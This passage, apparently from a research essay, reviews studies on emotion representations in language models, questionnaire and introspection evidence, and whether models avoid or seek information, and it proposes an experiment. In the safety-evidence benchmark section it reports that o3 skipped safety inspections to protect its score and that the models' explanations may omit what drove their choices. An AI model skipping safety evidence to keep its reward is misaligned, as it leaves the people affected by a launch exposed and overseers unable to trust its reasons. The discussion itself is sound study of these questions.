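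The last option in the table is like a doctor giving the right treatment without revealing the diagnosis, but it is easier to arrange. Software could pass the sensor's reading straight to the component that submits the guess and keep no record of the reading. An information-averse program might therefore lose little performance, and its designers might not notice that part of it was avoiding information.

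### Emotion concepts in language models

Training a language model might produce something that has the same effect as a utility function over beliefs, even though nobody writes one into the model. Some researchers have looked for emotions inside these models.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used recordings of its internal activity to find a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each emotion. Activity along these vectors depended on meaning, not just on emotional words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activity varied with the size of the dose.

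The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the vector for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the vector for "hostile" lowered it by 303. The emotion patterns therefore affect the model's stated preferences.

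This falls short of anticipatory utility. The painkiller example suggests a link from a judgement about danger to a representation of emotion, as in Caplin and Leahy's model, but the danger is to the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity that tracked the assistant's own emotions. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, though the model can use earlier text to track someone's feelings. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything, and their experiment on preferences involved activities and included no choices about information.

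*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises the conclusion that these patterns work like emotions. Fear also changes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do, whereas the evidence from Claude mainly shows changes in output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. To show that the fear belonged to the system, researchers would need to find a pattern that tracked the system's own history and couldn't be fully explained by human writing about emotion.

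Questionnaires provide weaker evidence. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire. Its scores indicated little or no anxiety at first and high anxiety after it read an account of a traumatic event, such as a military ambush. A relaxation exercise then lowered the scores, though not to their starting level.

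Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that a model could produce this whole pattern by predicting text, because its training data describe how people answer such questions after a trauma and after relaxing. They contrast the model with a rat that stops trying to escape electric shocks after a series it couldn't avoid, since the rat can't be imitating written accounts of learned helplessness. They reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce similar states in them, and none ruled out extrapolation from training text.

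Asking a model how it feels may not help either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a pattern for pain or an emotion into the activity of small open models. In 98.7 to 100 per cent of trials, the models gave the same answers as they did from the text alone, so their reports seem to have depended almost entirely on what they had read. Larger models may be better at detecting their own states, but a researcher would have to show this before relying on their reports.

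### Choices about information

The benchmark in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closest to testing information avoidance in language models. Four models had to choose between immediately launching a product, such as a medical or fraud-detection system, and inspecting safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

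When the evidence was free and created no further duties, all four models inspected it every time. Any dislike of bad news was too weak to outweigh the usefulness of the evidence, which could prevent a serious failure. The models may still have had feelings about information, since someone with a mild fear of bad news would have inspected the evidence too.

Deducting 60 points for inspecting the evidence reduced the inspection rate to 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 33 per cent for GPT-5.5, 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 per cent for o3. Many of the refusals to inspect may have been sensible. If every undetected problem caused a failure, inspecting would gain an average of 15 points before the deduction when the risk of a problem was 10 per cent and 105 points when it was 70 per cent, so it would be worth 60 points only at the higher risk.

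One result does resemble avoidance. When inspection was free but could lead to required repairs and to delay or cancellation, o3 inspected only 40 per cent of the time. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the required repairs, the figure rose to 86 per cent. o3 seems to have skipped inspections to protect its points, much as a patient might decline a test because an insurer would see the result. None of the models' explanations for skipping the evidence was classified as deliberate ignorance. This is weak evidence against deliberate ignorance, because the classification rules put any explanation that compared costs and benefits in a different category, and models' explanations don't always include what influenced their choices.

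Other models do the opposite and seek help even when it lowers their score. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let seven open models answer multiple-choice questions by themselves or consult an expert. When the penalty for consulting was highest, a correct answer from the expert earned at most −0.5 points, while the model's own answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Consulting the expert was therefore always worse, but the models still did it on 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of questions.

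The rest of the experiment suggests that the models did this because they were poor at working out expected scores and were swayed by irrelevant wording. This is a simpler explanation than the one an economist might give for a person who did the same, that she valued reassurance, or being right, more than points. The models could read the figures for accuracy and the penalty for asking, and could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger. But they identified the option with the higher expected score only 58.5 to 69 per cent of the time when they had to work it out from those figures, compared with 83.4 to 99.7 per cent when they were given both expected scores. Even when there was no penalty, telling them that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the seven models more likely to ask, by up to 23 percentage points.

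If a model declined information, it could be because of an arithmetic error, a phrase in the prompt, imitation of what people do, or a stable preference. Only a stable preference would count as utility from beliefs, and even that would not show whether the model felt anything.

### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model will give something up to avoid or receive information it can't use, though the tools for such an experiment already exist.

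The researchers would first use Sofroniew and colleagues' method to find two harmless tasks, one of which the model clearly prefers. A random draw would then decide which of the two the model had to do after twenty unrelated tasks. The model couldn't influence the draw or prepare for either task. It could choose to see the result immediately or only when the chosen task began, and the researchers would sometimes offer a few points for seeing it early and sometimes for waiting. They would have to check beforehand that the model reliably picks the larger of two rewards. The models that paid to consult an expert might not, and could fail the test for that reason alone.

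They would then vary the odds. If the model's utility falls with the square of p, its probability of getting the worse task, the number of points it gives up to stay ignorant should be proportional to p(1 − p). A model that would give up 25 points at even odds should give up 9 when the risk is 10 per cent. Choices that followed this curve across many wordings would be hard to explain as confusion.

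Imitation is harder to rule out. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking independent models to forecast the result, both for a person and for a model that has read the same text. If the forecasts match what the model does, it may just be continuing a familiar story. The researchers could make this less likely by using invented labels for the tasks and not mentioning tests, diagnoses or bad news. They could also strengthen or weaken the vectors for fear and calm while the model reads about the draw. If anticipation drives its choices, this should change what it would pay to wait for the result of the draw, but not what it would pay for an answer to a trivia question.

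Researchers should also run the test on a simple agent that has never seen human text and has a built-in belief reward of 4b(1 − b). That agent should give up other reward to stay ignorant. If the test failed to detect this, a negative result from a language model would be very weak evidence that the model gets no utility from beliefs.
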